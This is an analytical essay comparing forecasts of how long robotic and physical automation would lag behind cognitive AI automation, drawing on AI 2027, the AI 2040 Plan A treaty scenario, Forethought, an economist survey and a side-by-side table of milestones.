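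Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the scenario's team, describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome and mentions that other members expected slower automation. In its summary, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, most of the economy is automated by about 2029, and AI could survive without people from 2030. The last milestone is close to Cotra's milestone of self-sufficiency, so this timetable puts about two years between superintelligence and self-sufficiency.

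Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. He pushed it back to about 2030 during 2025, then moved it earlier again. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), his median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

### Red tape and sheet metal

Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, asks Kokotajlo whether robotics would speed up as much as software. Kokotajlo's answer treats robotics progress as an output of AI-automated research. He expects superintelligent systems to do the design work that he thinks most people picture companies of humans doing by gradual tinkering. These systems would use simulations and also learn more from each real-world experiment.

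Douthat accepts that AI might design a robot plumber but doubts the timetable, because someone still has to find land and organise supply chains. He would bet on five to ten years between the best design and large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but expects the process to go substantially faster. He imagines AI advisers telling a president that they could transform the economy in one year if the government removed obstacles, or in ten under existing regulations. The president would be inclined to agree to the faster route for fear of falling behind China. If Kokotajlo is right, the lag depends as much on what governments permit as on how quickly AI can improve robots.

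Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. In *AI 2027*, most AI progress happens inside data centres before robots matter much, so slow factory construction delays robots but not superintelligence.

People with industrial experience object that forecasters underestimate the second kind of bottleneck. Basic-sounding work, such as folding sheet metal, can be extremely hard for a machine to learn, and many ordinary factory tasks need someone who knows the trade. Even factories that could build more factories would need permits, raw materials and transport, which could take years to arrange. Physical industries have also matured more slowly than software. SpaceX, for example, is older than Facebook but was only approaching a stock-market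 listing in 2026.

The comparison with SpaceX is weak, since a company can launch rockets for years without selling shares to the public. The point about permits and materials is stronger because it applies however capable the AI is. The sheet-metal example is harder to judge. A defender of *AI 2027* could reply that AI able to do all AI research would probably also learn to fold metal, and that the objection's evidence comes from engineers who worked without such AI. The objection is therefore better support for a minimum build-out time than for a long delay in control software.

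### *AI 2040*, where governments limit the robots

In the team's next scenario, the limit is a deliberate policy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a deal in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team recommends this plan rather than predicting it, and puts the chance of something like it at only 5 to 20%, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The scenario's robot numbers are therefore the team's estimates of what industry could do under a treaty, not forecasts of when robots will arrive.

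Robots also arrive differently in Plan A, because the deal prohibits runaway AI research and superintelligent designers therefore can't produce them within a year or two. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes AI that advances under a shared limit and pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the top human experts. Those systems can soon take most white-collar jobs, and governments confine AI-driven industry to closely monitored zones.

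In the scenario, the zones fill with robots before AI matches top experts at almost all tasks, which happens only around 2035. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit on robot production of fourfold growth a year, or a doubling every six months. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, and demand is so strong that a permit for one costs about $200,000. If each robot did the work of six people, as in Forethought's example, 80 million would do the work of 480 million, far more than the United States employs. The lag could therefore be zero or even negative if it is measured from when AI matches top experts. Cognitive automation would probably come somewhat earlier, because it doesn't require matching the very best people.

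The $200,000 permit price is a sign that governments, rather than factories, are limiting the number of robots. A $100,000 robot would cost $300,000 with its permit. In Forethought's example it produces $240,000 of value a year, so it would still pay for itself in 15 months. This fits the reviewer's suspicion that the permit price is too low, although falling wages would reduce each robot's value. Better research can make each permitted robot more useful, but it can't shorten a delay caused by a cap on the number of robots.

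In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037. This could reflect physical automation, but the large dividend people receive from the AI economy may also have led some to leave jobs that robots couldn't yet do.

Readers who like Plan A still doubt its robot forecasts. The review predicts that a cap would slow economic growth significantly and that robots will spread faster than they do in the scenario. Its median date for a large shock to employment, without regulation, is 2031, so a cap in 2032 would come too late to prevent it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* is very favourable overall but asks for a more detailed explanation of the scenario's robot automation forecasts. This is a fair request, because someone who disagrees with the 80 million figure needs to know whether to dispute the assumptions about the robots' abilities, the factories or the treaty.

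### Other routes to a short lag

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Forethought, 2026) divides that transformation into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines build more of themselves, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. The robotics lag covers the first phase and the early part of the second. Forethought expects this industrial growth to start after AI begins rapidly improving itself, and to be slower at first.

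Davidson and MacAskill also argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, and discuss whether the physical economy could eventually double every week. This growth rate depends on how fast machines multiply once they can do the work, so it is compatible with a long lag before then, and with Lee's view of how long it will take to make a good robotic hand.

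They raise the possibility that an authoritarian country could lose the race to advanced AI but win the race to build an industrial economy. The lag would then differ between countries. If one country reached cognitive automation in 2030 and took eight years to automate physical work, a rival that started in 2032 but took four years would finish two years earlier. Most models use a single worldwide lag, so they cannot represent this difference.

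Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, describes a similar mechanism without the growth theory. It argues that AI that could do most knowledge work would speed up research on robot software and possibly hardware, and that capable general-purpose robots would attract huge investment once they seemed within reach. The blog calls this "handwaving" and gives no value for how much faster research would go. But it does include faster research and increased investment, which a fixed lag leaves out.

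Some people in humanoid robotics were already arguing in 2024 that general robots would arrive with almost no lag after general AI, if the hardware was ready. They reasoned that both face the same difficulties. A robot and an AI assistant that orders a taxi both have to act without knowing exactly what will happen next, judge when they are likely to fail, and learn from the results. Two years later, the evidence is mixed. General AI models can now control robot arms on simple tabletop tasks, but robots still struggle with unfamiliar objects and places. The claim also covers only ability, so even if it is right, the robots would still have to be built at scale.

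*Android Dreams*, a scenario about the robot industry, attributes the delay to fitting robots into real workplaces. In the scenario, this takes as long as solving the AI problem, even though manufacturing costs fall by 20% with every doubling of output. A forecaster who agreed would add years for installation and training that better controllers and cheaper bodies would not remove.

### What a survey can and can't reveal

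The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists how closely different scenarios would match the world in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI works at the level of a highly competent chief executive, and robots move easily around any home, work faster and more reliably than people, and do every task in autonomous factories. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

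The survey can't measure the lag because its scenario combines cognitive and physical automation. An economist who expects brilliant AI managers in 2030 and good household robots in 2040 has to decide which half of the scenario matters more. Measuring the lag would require asking each person for the two dates separately.

Forecasts that give robots their own probability have a related problem. That probability depends partly on how close to the deadline cognitive automation is likely to arrive, even though it looks like a judgement about how hard robotics is. Suppose cognitive automation is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2028 to 2047, which gives it a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. The chance of physical automation by then is 40% with a five-year lag and 15% with a ten-year lag. If cognitive automation does arrive by the end of 2040, the chance that robots will also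 have arrived by then is therefore 62% with the shorter lag and 23% with the longer one.

The economists' growth forecasts point to a disagreement with *AI 2027* that is separate from the lag. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists expect growth of 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario, which would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than their main forecast of 2.5% would. An economy growing at 3.5% doubles in about 20 years, while the zones in *AI 2027* would double in one year. So persuading these economists that excellent robots would exist by 2030 wouldn't persuade them that machines would rapidly build more machines.

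### The same milestones side by side

The forecasts start and stop the clock at such different points that their numbers are hard to compare directly.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | At the debate | AI can survive and grow without people | Median of 50 years | Past technologies and the difficulty of matching human bodies |
| Cotra | At the debate | The same | More likely than not within 10 years | Parallel automation and much smarter AI |
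| Brooks | 2025 | First profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity | More than 10 years | Progress by human researchers |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman AI researcher | A million robots a month | 15 months | Faster research, investment and waived rules |
| Douthat | Best design for a robot plumber | Large numbers of robot factories | 5 to 10 years | Past experience of building things |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | AI at top-expert level, around 2035 | 80 million American robots, in 2032 | About minus 3 years | Industrial growth under a treaty |

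Measuring the forecasts between the same start and end points narrows some gaps and widens others. The gap between Douthat and *AI 2027* narrows because Douthat's five to ten years begins only when the design is finished. The comparable figure in *AI 2027* is the time its factories take to multiply, not the time since the first superhuman researcher. The gap between Brooks and Cotra becomes much wider, because Brooks allows more than ten years just for the first profitable humanoid, whereas Cotra's ten years also covers mines, chip factories and power stations.

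Kokotajlo and Douthat both assume that AI does the research and that construction then takes additional time. They disagree about how long the build-out would take and how readily governments would waive their rules. Better evidence on factory construction, permits and the supply of parts could narrow their disagreement. Binder's estimates are part of the same dispute, since most of the delay in them is also build-out.

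Lee and Kokotajlo disagree partly about the structure of the forecast. Lee projects from companies in which people did the research, and Kokotajlo thinks that record stops being relevant once AI does it. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably solve the problem eventually, so he doesn't hold a pure fixed-lag view. But learning that AI research would be fully automated in 2028 might not move his date for robots by much, so his pass-through is probably low. Kokotajlo expects almost any delay to AI research to delay robots too.
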